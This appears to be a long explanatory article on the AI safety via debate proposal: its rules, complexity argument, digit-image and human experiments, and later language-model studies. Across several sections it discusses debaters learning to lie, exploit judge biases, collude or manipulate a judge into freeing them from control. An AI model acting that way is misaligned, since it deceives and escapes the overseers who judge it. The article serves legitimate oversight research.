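# When AI debate became possible to run: what its proponents expected it to need, and what turned out to matter

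## How the debate game works and what it takes to run it

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that people can neither answer nor check themselves. Two systems argue against each other, and a judge who may know much less than either decides which won. Training rewards the systems only for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. They wanted machines to debate in ordinary language with people as judges. No language model that year could sustain an argument, so their only machine experiment had two programs reveal pixels of handwritten digits to an image classifier. Researchers did not measure debates between language models until 2023.

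### Tasks that people can neither do nor check

People supervise machines most easily on tasks they can do themselves. Someone who can label a photograph, or guide a robot gripper to a block, can supply examples for the machine to imitate. Other tasks are too hard for people to do, but they can easily recognise a good result. Hardly anyone could steer a robot joint by joint through a backflip, for example, but anyone can watch an attempt and say how good it was. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a language model into a useful assistant, relies on this kind of checking. People score or rank the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

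On the hardest tasks, the person can do neither. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced the proposal, gives the example of an agent that coordinates a large set of industrial robots. Another example is a long proof in a branch of mathematics the reader has never studied. If people score such outputs anyway, they reward whatever looks right to them. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that when raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that would let people supervise AI systems on such tasks.

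An obvious remedy is to train the system to point out flaws in answers as well as to give answers. But an alleged flaw may not be real, or may be as hard to judge as the answer was, so someone has to say what is wrong with the objection, and then what is wrong with that reply. In the debate that Irving and colleagues describe, this continues until the dispute reaches something the judge can settle.

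### The rules

The simplest version has two debaters and five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

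The judge follows plain instructions, such as to favour whichever debater said the most useful true thing. Both debaters are normally copies of a single model, which improves by playing against itself. This technique, called self-play, is also behind the strongest Go programs, and it keeps the two sides evenly matched. People do not have to judge every round, because a second model can learn to predict their verdicts. The proposal uses debate to produce a training signal. After training, the system can answer at step 2 and skip the argument, so users might never read a debate.

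Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a traveller who asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which the traveller had not considered, and now Alaska looks right. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no further argument that she expects to change the traveller's mind, she resigns, and the answer is Bali.

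The traveller felt ready to decide twice before the debate ended, and one of those decisions would have been wrong. So the debate continues until a debater gives up or the statements run out, even if the judge feels sure earlier. Debaters also can't change their answers. If Alice had answered the Bali suggestion with "wait, Hawaii", she would have conceded that Alaska lost to Bali, and Bob should win. This rule is meant for debaters at the end of training, who should have opened with their best answer. The proposal acknowledges that the rule would be absurd among friends planning a trip.

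### Why one line of argument can stand for the rest

The holiday debate leaves out nearly everything relevant to the choice, including beaches, flight costs, jet lag and the weather in each month. All the possible points, replies and replies to replies form a tree that branches at every turn. The full reason Bali is the right answer is the whole tree, which is far too large for anyone to read. The debate shows the judge a single path through it.

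The judge can learn about the other paths from that one because the debaters chose it while trying to win. If Alice had a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it, since she knows the arguments as well as Bob does. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, follow one of the paths she didn't take. Alice complains that Bali is too hot, Bob says that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold, Alice says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob points out that it is January. Alice loses on that path too, arguably by more. Similarly, an amateur who cannot evaluate any individual move in a game between two Go professionals can still get a fair idea of who is better by watching the game and counting the score.

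The inference depends on the debaters being able to predict which arguments will succeed. If Alice is bad at this, her defeat over the passport is poor evidence about the argument over the heat. Irving and Askell accept that answers would then get worse, but they hope that misleading the judge would at least remain a losing strategy when the debaters are well matched.

A counting problem from the 2018 paper shows how much work debate can save the judge. Alice states how many of the 2ⁿ numbers of up to *n* bits are prime, which is too many numbers for the judge to test when *n* is large. She also states the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is false, at least one of the half counts is false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half, Bob again names the false part, and after about *n* splits they disagree about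 a single number, which the judge tests. With *n* = 100, the debate takes about a hundred exchanges, while direct counting would take more than 10³⁰ tests. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob loses whichever half he disputes.

The general result replaces the human judge with a fast program *H* that returns 1 when Alice wins. In a debate of two statements, Alice has a winning opening on question *q* if ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1, meaning that some statement *x* wins against every possible reply *y*. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". A judge working alone can answer questions in the complexity class P, and a judge checking one proposed solution can answer questions in NP. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate with perfect play can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a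 polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy. It assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge follows a fixed procedure without error, and neither assumption holds when a language model argues in front of a person.

### The central claim

Strong play, then, brings out whichever argument the judge will find decisive, but this doesn't guarantee that the argument is true. For that, the proposal relies on what it calls its central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

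The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie is plausible, because a liar has to defend a whole story while the opponent can choose one place to break it. But people tend to accept what they already believe, and a refutation does not help if the judge cannot follow it. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical matter. It could be true of debates about holidays but not moral philosophy, and it could depend on the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that language models were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer on one reading-comprehension task. Other settings would need their own evidence.

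### How experimenters describe a debate

The usual score is *judge accuracy*, the share of questions on which the judge chooses the correct answer. It means little unless we know how the judge would have done without the debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore also had their judge models answer the questions directly, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges for an answer both before and after the debate. Accuracy can also make a judge look better than it is. If 70% of a model's proposed solutions are right, a judge that approves all of them scores 70%, so some experiments separately measure how well judges catch wrong answers.

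The standard comparison is *consultancy*, in which one model argues for one answer and nobody opposes it, as if Bob alone advised the traveller and no one brought up the passport. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a worst-case version of RLHF, and made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. This makes it a rather easy baseline to beat, because a judge who believes every word scores exactly 50%. In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses its own answer, so the same judge is right whenever the consultant is. In the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the consultant chose correctly on 84% of the text questions that came without a hidden article. The claim that debate beats consultancy is therefore much stronger when the consultancy is open.

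An experiment also needs debaters who have an advantage over the judge. In an *information gap*, the debaters can see something the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues let debaters read a science-fiction story and show short certified quotations to a judge who had not read it. The certification matters because it gives the judge something to check. If only the debaters saw how a coin landed, no debate could settle the question. In a *capability gap*, everyone sees the same material, but the debaters are better at the task. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired a debater that could solve 62.5% of a set of visual logic puzzles by itself with a judge that could solve 12.5%.

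The capability gap is closer than hidden information to what the proposal is about. Irving and colleagues turned to hidden information in 2018 because few systems were better than people at anything, and described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Both substitutes have drawbacks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that a weaker model acting as judge may reason too poorly to follow the arguments, which makes its verdicts noisy, whereas hiding information leaves the judge's reasoning intact. Elasky and colleagues worry that with hidden texts, a judge may improve simply because the debaters give it evidence it lacked, without getting any better at telling good arguments from bad.

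The last distinction is who picks the sides. In an *assigned debate*, the experimenter tells Alice to defend Alaska whatever she thinks of it. In an *open debate*, at least one debater chooses, so Alice recommends the place she would actually pick. The 2018 game is fully open, and its designers stress that nobody has to lie. But they assigned sides in their own experiment, reasoning that if an honest player beats every liar, honesty is the strategy that training would find. In their 2024 open debates, Kenton and colleagues let one debater choose an answer and gave the other the opposite one. In another open format, Elasky and colleagues let a critic agree or disagree with a proposed solution. Both can be right, so the game is not strictly zero-sum.

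### Three senses of "possible to run"

Running a debate can mean three things, which became possible at different times.

Debate is possible in the weakest sense once models can argue coherently, which means taking a position, holding it for several turns and answering what the opponent actually said. In its May 2018 announcement, OpenAI judged that language models were not yet good enough for this, and nine months later Irving and Askell still considered natural-language debate well beyond existing systems. By 2024, Kenton and colleagues found cogent, well-structured arguments on a broad range of topics in their transcripts. Fluency alone does little to help an overseer, though. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 debaters in 2023, judges did no better with debate than with consultancy.

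The second sense is that an experiment can measure whether debate makes a judge more accurate. The experiment needs questions with known answers, a judge who does not know them, some gap between judge and debaters, and a baseline. Irving and Askell proposed putting people in all three roles so that research need not wait for the models. Michael and colleagues used human debaters and measured a judge accuracy of 84% for debate and 74% for consultancy. Any such experiment requires the experimenter to know the right answers, although debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

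In the third sense, which is the one the proposal was written for, debate provides the reward in training. A model repeatedly debates itself, and its weights are updated based on the judge's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one copy of a model solves a mathematics problem, another criticises the solution, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether the solver wins. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) had earlier trained debaters on questions about stories hidden from the judge, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

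Training debaters demands more of the judge than a one-off experiment does, because the debaters keep learning what sways it. Models that are only prompted to debate have not had the chance to search for the judge's weak spots. Kenton and colleagues conceded in 2024 that the theory promises accurate supervision only once training has converged, and they treated their own untrained debaters as a proxy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument a developer would have to make that a debate-trained system is safe to use inside an AI company. High judge accuracy with untrained debaters does not establish two of the argument's four steps: that the system has become good at the debate game, and that being good at it means being mostly honest.

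## 2018: The proposal's requirements and its digit-image experiment

Irving, Christiano and Amodei could not say in 2018 whether debate would work, but they were fairly specific about what it would need. They did not put these requirements in one list. Most appear in a long chapter on reasons to worry, and the others in the introduction, the description of the game, the variations on it and the closing requests for research. The main ones are:

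- language models much better than those of 2018
- debaters of roughly equal strength
- self-play that finds strong play and stays there
- judges above some threshold of ability
- a learned model of the judge, which may be less capable than the debaters
- debates that settle within a few statements
- no large loss of performance compared with other ways of training

Irving and colleagues attached no number to any of these.

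### Debaters who can argue and are evenly matched

In their introduction, Irving and colleagues note that dialogue systems were still far from human performance and hard to evaluate. At the end of the paper, they ask for tests in natural language with real people "as soon as possible". They don't give a date or say how good a language model would have to be. They do think a narrower form of dialogue might be manageable sooner.

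Ten months later, in the podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (Future of Life Institute, 2019), Irving described a smaller first step. One model answers a question and another makes a single counterargument, perhaps just by pointing to the wrong word or phrase in the answer. In theory, this could help a judge more than the answer alone. A model that can only mark an error could therefore take part in a very short debate, long before any model could sustain an argument for dozens of turns.

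Each debater must also be able to answer the other. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he cannot refute. Self-play removes most of this difference in strength, but one debater still has to speak first. Irving and colleagues expected any advantage from speaking order to be measurable and suggested ways to cancel it. The debaters could speak simultaneously, they could hold a second debate with the order reversed, or the judge could give one side a head start, as the second player in Go receives 6.5 points. They also suggested letting each debater read the other's internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Bob would then easily notice when Alice was lying on purpose, but he would still have to convince the judge.

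The hope that self-play would produce good debaters came from Go. Irving said in the Future of Life Institute interview that he had been thinking about training one module to explain a system's answers, another to explain those explanations, and so on, which seemed endless and inefficient. Then DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo showed how well machines could learn two-player zero-sum games. The series of modules becomes such a game if each module looks for flaws in what the previous one produced. Irving also preferred two-player games with no hidden information, because the known algorithms for poker or ten-player games are more complicated and work less well.

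Training would have to find something close to a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues hoped that at every equilibrium of the debate game, both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they could. But they knew of no theory that explained why self-play should settle at an equilibrium. They described how both debaters might become honest and then lose the skill of exposing lies because there were none left to expose. One of them could then start lying again and win for a while. Training against a pool of earlier versions of the opponent sometimes prevents such cycles. The first AlphaGo used such a pool, but later versions worked without one.

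Even stable training would only get debaters near the equilibrium, since no practical system plays perfectly. The proposal's designers hoped that debaters near it would sometimes miss an argument but would not try to mislead, though they admitted that this hope was "far from a solid argument".

### Judges who are good enough

The requirement about judges, under the heading "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?", concerns *belief bias*, people's tendency to evaluate an argument by whether it fits their existing beliefs rather than whether it is valid. Suppose Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. Bob's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Because a debate follows only one line of argument, he may never get to establish them. Irving and colleagues inferred from their complexity result that there is "some threshold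 of judge performance" above which only the debaters' ability limits what debate can do, but they did not know whether people are above it. Irving and Askell built a simple model of this threshold in 2019.

If people were below the threshold, experimenters could take a majority vote among several judges, give better judges more weight, or train the judges. Different instructions might also help, since some research had found that people score higher on science tests when told to answer with what is known rather than what they believe. Or it might be enough to know which questions people judge badly. The debaters would also learn to influence the judge's biases, which would help only if biases are easier to reduce than to amplify.

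In a later online comment, Irving explained that systematic bias is a serious problem because debate is a fast way to evaluate an enormous computation, in which people would otherwise follow every branch of every argument. If people are systematically biased, the full computation may go wrong even if training makes the debaters carry it out faithfully.

Even an unbiased judge has to be able to follow the argument. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is in a lemma on page 1729, and Bob defends the lemma. After some exchanges, they agree that the object in question is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice still denies that the object is unique. A judge who doesn't know what these terms mean can see that her denial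 contradicts what she has granted. Alice can't switch to another step, because she has committed to where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, and asked whether people really are good at checking logical statements full of words they don't understand.

Judges would also have to follow some unusual rules. In competitive debating, a team loses points for leaving an argument unanswered. Here Bob needs to refute only one of Alice's arguments, even if she made five, because otherwise the debate could not follow a single line of argument. A judge may find this unnatural, particularly if a point Bob left unanswered was moving. Under the 2018 rules, judges were also supposed to vote against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule in 2023, partly because a judge can't always tell whether a debater has lied.

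Sometimes the best answer is that nobody knows. The judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater can defend that answer against an opponent who claims to know more. Otherwise "I don't know" would win every debate. Irving and colleagues thought honest ignorance was an acceptable way for debate to fail, but that a successful lie could be disastrous.

In the 2018 game, the judge says nothing until the end. Irving later considered this an obvious omission. He told Daniel Filan in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022) that judges need to ask clarifying questions and say what they currently think, in case they have misunderstood something.

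Irving and colleagues argued that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so the model that predicts people's verdicts need not be as smart as the debaters and could learn from less data. Experimenters could test this assumption by showing the same debate to the model and to a person. If the assumption is false, the method has a bootstrapping problem. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that if the judge model had to reach human level before the debaters could be trained, it would first have to be aligned by some other means. He regarded this as unresolved.

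### The danger of rewarding persuasion

Training rewards debaters for convincing a judge, which sounds like training them to deceive. Irving and colleagues gave this worry its own heading, "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They had tried changing the game to ease the worry, but found that the changes made the game worse. If both debaters earn a reward for being honest, for instance, the game is no longer zero-sum, and someone has to decide what counts as honest. The debaters could then collude by telling lies that fit together. The game's only protection is an opponent who gains by exposing a lie, so it has to keep that opponent. They also pointed out that ordinary reinforcement learning already produces systems that fool their reward functions.

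A very capable debater might even manipulate the judge into doing something dangerous. The 2018 proposal was to keep statements short, on the assumption that one short sentence is unlikely to be enough to manipulate the judge, and to let Bob win by pointing out the attempt. These measures would not stop a debater whose first successful attempt also frees it from control. Keeping statements short also conflicts somewhat with keeping debates short, because a complicated argument then takes more turns.

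### Short debates without a large loss of performance

The proposal requires that the number of statements be "reasonably low" and that, by the last one, further argument no longer change the judge's mind. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side, debate is not working. Experimenters can measure this by asking for the judge's opinion at several points. In the podcast episode *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* (The Cognitive Revolution), Irving recalled that the debates imagined in the original paper could run to dozens of rounds.

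Some easy questions cannot be settled by a short debate of the kind proposed in 2018. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving gives the example of the average height of everyone in the world. If Bob disputes Alice's figure, she has to give averages for parts of the world. He picks the part he thinks is wrong, and they repeat this with smaller groups until they reach a single person. A quicker method is to pick someone at random and penalise Alice by the square of the difference between her figure and that person's height. Her best move is then to state the true average at once. Irving thought it would be embarrassing to present an elaborate method for AI safety that could not quickly answer a trivial statistical question.

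A short debate also needs debaters strong enough to find the decisive point. Suppose Alice says there are no black swans when exactly one exists. Bob can win in one move by pointing to it, but if he can't find it, the false claim stands.

The requirement about performance appears under the heading "Will agents trained for debate lose performance?" A network might need more capacity to argue well than to know the answer. Systems trained by debate would then be weaker than their competitors, so developers would be less likely to use them. Irving and colleagues gave some reasons for hope: ordinary training often needs auxiliary networks too, looking for objections to one's own view is a good way to think, and people might prefer to do without answers that nobody can explain. But in OpenAI's announcement, they accepted that debaters use more computation than systems trained to answer directly,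 and that debate could lose to cheaper, less safe methods.

Irving added a harder case in the Future of Life Institute interview. A system that has learned from years of weather records may predict rain accurately without having an argument to give a judge. Debate as described in 2018 could not use that kind of pattern recognition.

### The complexity analogy, with small numbers

The proposal's designers thought a limited judge might be enough because of the PSPACE result. A small case of the prime-counting game shows how the game exposes a lie. There are six primes from 0 to 15: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. The table follows her claim through each halving of the range.

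| Range | Alice's count | True count | Bob disputes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | yes |
| 0–7 | 4 | 4 | no |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | yes |
| 8–11 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| 12–13 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 14 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | yes |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the count above it, then tests whether 15 is prime. Alice loses because 15 is 3 × 5. Wherever she had put the surplus prime, Bob could have followed it down through the counts to a single number for the judge to test.

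Here the judge tests one number instead of sixteen. On large problems, the debate also takes far fewer steps than even the faster ways of counting. For numbers of up to *n* bits, the best known method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps, or roughly 10¹⁵ when *n* = 100.

The same halving works for a long simulation whose steps follow fixed rules. Alice states the result at the end and at the midpoint, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can run. This form of the method does not work when the steps are random, a problem later protocols had to deal with.

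Irving and colleagues also matched the complexity classes to ways of training. In supervised learning the judge supplies the answers, which corresponds to P. In reinforcement learning the system proposes an answer and the judge checks it, which corresponds to NP. A debate with a fixed number of statements corresponds to a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that extends from NP towards PSPACE.

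The assumption that the judge never errs is demanding, because a judge with a 1% chance of error at each step would finish a hundred-step debate without an error only about 37% of the time. A short memory matters less in theory, because the result still holds for a judge who can look at only a few consecutive statements at a time, although the authors suspected that real people would judge worse that way.

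The assumption of unlimited computing power is just as demanding. Bob can pick out the false count in the example only because he knows the true one. For the hundred-bit problem, he would need exact counts for ranges containing more than 10²⁹ numbers. If neither debater can work these out, Alice can make up counts that add up, and Bob has to guess where the error is. Irving said in the Cognitive Revolution interview that the original paper treated the model as able to answer every question, which will never be true of a real system.

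### The digit experiment

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Machines could already recognise these easily, so the experimenters made the task hard by hiding the image from the judge.

1. The two debaters see the whole image, and the judge sees none of it.
2. One debater names the correct digit and the other names a wrong one.
3. They take turns revealing one pixel each, up to a total of four or six.
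4. The judge gives each of the two digits a score based on the revealed pixels, and the higher score wins.

The debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the written digit, and they could not misreport a pixel. In the example in OpenAI's announcement, the image shows a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which both digits have. The honest debater answers with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s are blank, and wins.

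The judge was a small neural network trained in advance to classify digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% with four. The experimenters stopped training it before the debates. Training it during them would have required giving it the right answers, which debate is supposed to work without.

Both debaters chose their moves with the same method, *Monte Carlo tree search*, rather than with neural networks. The method explores possible continuations of a game and concentrates on the promising ones. Before each move, the program ran 10,000 explorations, each ending with the judge's verdict on a possible final set of pixels, and then made the move it had explored most.

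In the main version, the liar had to commit to a false digit before either player revealed a pixel. For each image, the experimenters ran a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and the liar won the image if any lie succeeded. Because the search is partly random, taking the best of nine results would favour the liar by luck, so they averaged three runs for each lie. In a version that was harder for the honest player, the liar did not commit to a digit, the judge chose among all ten, and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar.

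| Pixels | Who moves first | Accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, no commitment | Honest wins, liar commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | honest player | | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | liar | | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | **average** | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | honest player | | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | liar | | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | **average** | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the honest player wins, the judge has chosen the right digit, so these percentages are also the judge's accuracy. Debate with commitment raised that accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% for six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% for four. Without the averaging over three runs, the figures after debate were 87.7% and 83.8%.

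Commitment makes such a difference because the honest player then knows what to refute. If the liar says "8", the honest player can use all its pixels to show that the digit is not an 8. Without commitment, the same few pixels have to rule out nine digits, and the liar can switch to any digit they leave open. The gain comes from choosing different pixels against different lies, not from giving the judge only two digits to choose from. If the pixels stayed the same in all nine games, the true digit would beat every rival exactly when it was the judge's top choice out of ten, so the score would not rise. Irving and colleagues saw this as illustrating why short debates can work, since stating a position in advance reduces the number of arguments the other side has to cover.

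The honest player did better when it moved second, particularly without commitment. With four pixels and no commitment, it won 68.4% of games when it moved second and 51.0% when it moved first. The judge was especially easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9, probably because the rules banned revealing background. The quickest way to show that a digit is not an 8 is to reveal a gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

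### What the digits could test

The experiment showed that a weak judge can learn more from evidence chosen by two opponents, one of whom is trying to mislead it, than from random evidence. But with this particular judge, the liar still won on 11.1% of images in the best version. If the search came close to perfect play, lying was the winning strategy on those images, and a debater trained only to win would learn to lie about them.

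The experiment did not test most of the requirements. The debaters used no language, and the only false statement they could make was the name of the digit. Every pixel was genuine, so the experiment tested selective use of true evidence rather than the refutation of false claims. The debaters were search programs that did not learn and could consult the judge about every continuation they considered, which Irving and colleagues described as modelling perfect generalisation by the debaters. The experiment therefore could not show whether self-play would be stable, or whether learning to argue would reduce a network's ability to answer. The length was fixed, so the experiment did not test whether debates settle. The judge had weaknesses, as the 8s and 9s show, but no opinions about the subject.

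*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, published in November 2018, described the results as promising. It left open whether truth keeps its advantage when statements are not easy to check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

Irving told the Future of Life Institute in 2019 that the first experiments had used images "because it's easier", and that his group was trying to move to language. He described his earlier safety work to Filan as thought experiments and "little toy models". The group then needed real language to find out how its methods behaved, because people talk through problems in language.

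### Cats, dogs and hidden knowledge

Irving and colleagues had people play both debaters and the judge so that the debate could include language. They built a website on which the debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge sees a blank rectangle. The debaters can say anything and draw boxes to show where things are. Each may reveal one pixel per game, and these pixels are the only information guaranteed to be true.

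Alice, who is honest, says that the centre of a small box is the cat's green eye. Bob has to claim that the animal is a dog, so he says the green is a blade of grass in front of the dog. Alice replies that grass would continue to the top or bottom of the box. With each lie, Bob has to invent more false details, until he and Alice disagree about the colour of a particular point, which she then reveals.

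One pixel is enough because Bob can win by revealing any point whose colour Alice has described falsely. She can describe as many points as she likes, and if Bob doesn't reveal a point, he has in effect accepted her description of it. This settles disputes about colour, but a dispute about whether a green patch is an eye or grass still depends on the judge's sense of what is plausible.

The OpenAI team played the game informally and found it "extremely difficult to lie" when everyone knew how to play, but they published no win rates. In the announcement, Irving and colleagues say they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because people find it hard to invent a detailed, consistent lie on the spot. A machine might not have that difficulty. The authors also recognised that someone could accept that debate works for questions about cats and dogs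 and still doubt that it would talk people out of mistaken moral views.

In both image games, the debaters "know more" than the judge rather than think better. Hiding the image from the judge gave the debaters an advantage that experimenters could control exactly. Irving and colleagues used the full image to represent information beyond human scale, and each pixel to represent a point made in conversation. They also proposed a version with a hidden Wikipedia page, in which only one word could be revealed.

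Later experiments, such as the one in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, kept the design but hid a story instead of an image, so debaters revealed quotations instead of pixels. Hidden text poorly represents other advantages that the original paper said an expert might have over a judge, including more time and more expertise. "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" Irving asked in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*. He observed that in the tests up to then it was knowledge, but that it might be something else in a task that depends on reasoning, or in wiring a house. A debater who knows more can settle a dispute by revealing a pixel or a quotation, but one whose advantage is better reasoning may have nothing to reveal, because the judge can already see all the evidence.

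## 2019–2020: Experiments with people in place of the models

In 2019, only people could out-reason a judge in ordinary language, so Irving and his OpenAI colleague Amanda Askell proposed in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that people play the debaters until models could. Two people who knew a subject would argue about it in front of a human judge who didn't. By the time models could take over, researchers would know which debate rules worked and how well people judged.

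Irving and Askell gave no date for that. They wrote that it was "unclear when or if ML [machine learning] systems will reach various levels of capability", and that the methods for training them might change too. But people would stay the same, so some of what researchers learned about judges would remain useful even if another method replaced debate.

Researchers who study how people use computers already had a similar method, the Wizard of Oz technique, in which a person plays the machine. Users usually don't know this, but in the debate experiments everyone would. The experiments would need no machine learning, but they would need people who know how to study judgement and bias, and Irving and Askell didn't think a background in machine learning was enough for that. When OpenAI announced *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, it said it planned to hire social scientists to work on the problem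 full time.

### Judges above and below the threshold

The 2018 proposal inferred that debate needs judges above some threshold of ability. Irving and Askell built on this idea with a model in which debate amplifies both good and bad judgement. One of their examples is an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés. Employers responded at different rates to otherwise identical résumés depending on whether the name sounded white or African American.

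Suppose a judge has to decide whether to call an applicant back, and Alice appeals to the same prejudice. If the judge drops the prejudice once Bob points it out, Bob wins, and training teaches debaters to expose prejudice. If the judge likes having it confirmed, Alice wins, and training teaches debaters to exploit it. Debate would therefore help judges who accept correction make better decisions than they would alone, but lead other judges to make worse ones.

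Askell had presented the idea in 2018 at EA Global in London, an effective altruism conference, where she described a threshold of "rationality and goodness" and called the hypothesis speculative. In the 2019 paper, she and Irving added that the threshold might vary by question, or that there might be a wide range of judges for whom debate neither clearly helps nor harms. They did not know which side of the threshold people are on.

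If ordinary people turned out to be too weak as judges, experimenters could look for or train better ones. Irving and Askell called these hypothetical judges "superjudges", after the superforecasters in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. These were amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. Their skill came partly from methods that other people could practise, and working in teams improved it further. Even brief training in probability made ordinary forecasters more accurate a year or two later.

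Superjudges would be harder to identify than superforecasters. Events eventually show whether a forecaster was right, but debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check. Experimenters would have to pick judges using questions with known answers, then hope that their skill carries over to other subjects. Expertise often doesn't carry over, though Irving and Askell thought the ability to evaluate arguments might.

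Combining judges has a similar threshold. The majority of three independent judges is right about 65% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 35% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Irving and Askell recommended giving up on questions that people judge badly however the judges are organised, and training the system to admit that it cannot answer them.

### Choosing a test

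The experiments were supposed to find out whether honesty is the winning strategy for a particular task and judge. Irving and Askell listed nine criteria for the task, of which these are the main ones:

- The experimenters know the right answer, but the judge does not.
- There is a plausible wrong answer.
- The debaters know more than the judge.
- The full argument for the right answer is too long for one debater to write out.
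- The judge can check some facts.
- The liar has no human "tells", such as an odd tone of voice or a pause to invent something.
- There are enough questions, debaters and judges for reliable statistics.

Ideally, the task would also be realistic and involve a known human bias. Few tasks meet all these conditions. The cat-and-dog game has an endless supply of questions, but it is unrealistic, and a judge can easily expose the liar by asking for many details quickly. Debates between scientists are realistic, but scientists are expensive and may be bad at lying.

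Experiments with people could make debate look better than it is if honest debaters win only because their opponents have never practised deceiving anyone. A model would have been trained to do whatever wins, so experimenters have to train human debaters to play well before measuring how well the judges do. Some later experimenters looked for people who already had relevant practice. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes hiring half of New York University's debate team.

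Using human judgement to align an advanced system would be a much larger task. Irving and Askell could not rule out needing tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions, such as answering a question or judging a debate. These figures were guesses, not calculations from debate experiments. In her talk, Askell compared this scale to the amount of practice game-playing programs need. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, played nearly five million games of Go during training.

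### Two debates about computer science

OpenAI researchers had already tried a few expert debates among themselves. One was about whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. A problem is in P if a fast algorithm can always give the right answer without making random choices. BPP is defined the same way, except that the algorithm may make random choices and sometimes be wrong, as long as it is right clearly more than half the time.

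To avoid tells, the debaters wrote the transcript with little input from the layperson in the room, then showed it to several others. The layperson in the room misunderstood the question and believed the liar. According to Irving and Askell, the misunderstanding would have been easy to correct, but the honest debater didn't know what the layperson was thinking. Irving later called this weakness in the 2018 rules an obvious omission.

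In another debate, the judge could comment and ask questions throughout. The topic was how fast quantum computers can solve *satisfiability*, the problem of whether some setting of a circuit's inputs makes its output true. Red, the liar, said a circuit with *N* inputs takes about *N*² steps. Blue said the number probably grows exponentially. With 100 inputs, Red's figure is 10,000 steps, while a well-known quantum method that Blue cited takes about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵. Nobody has proved which answer is right, so the "correct" answer was the one both debaters believed.

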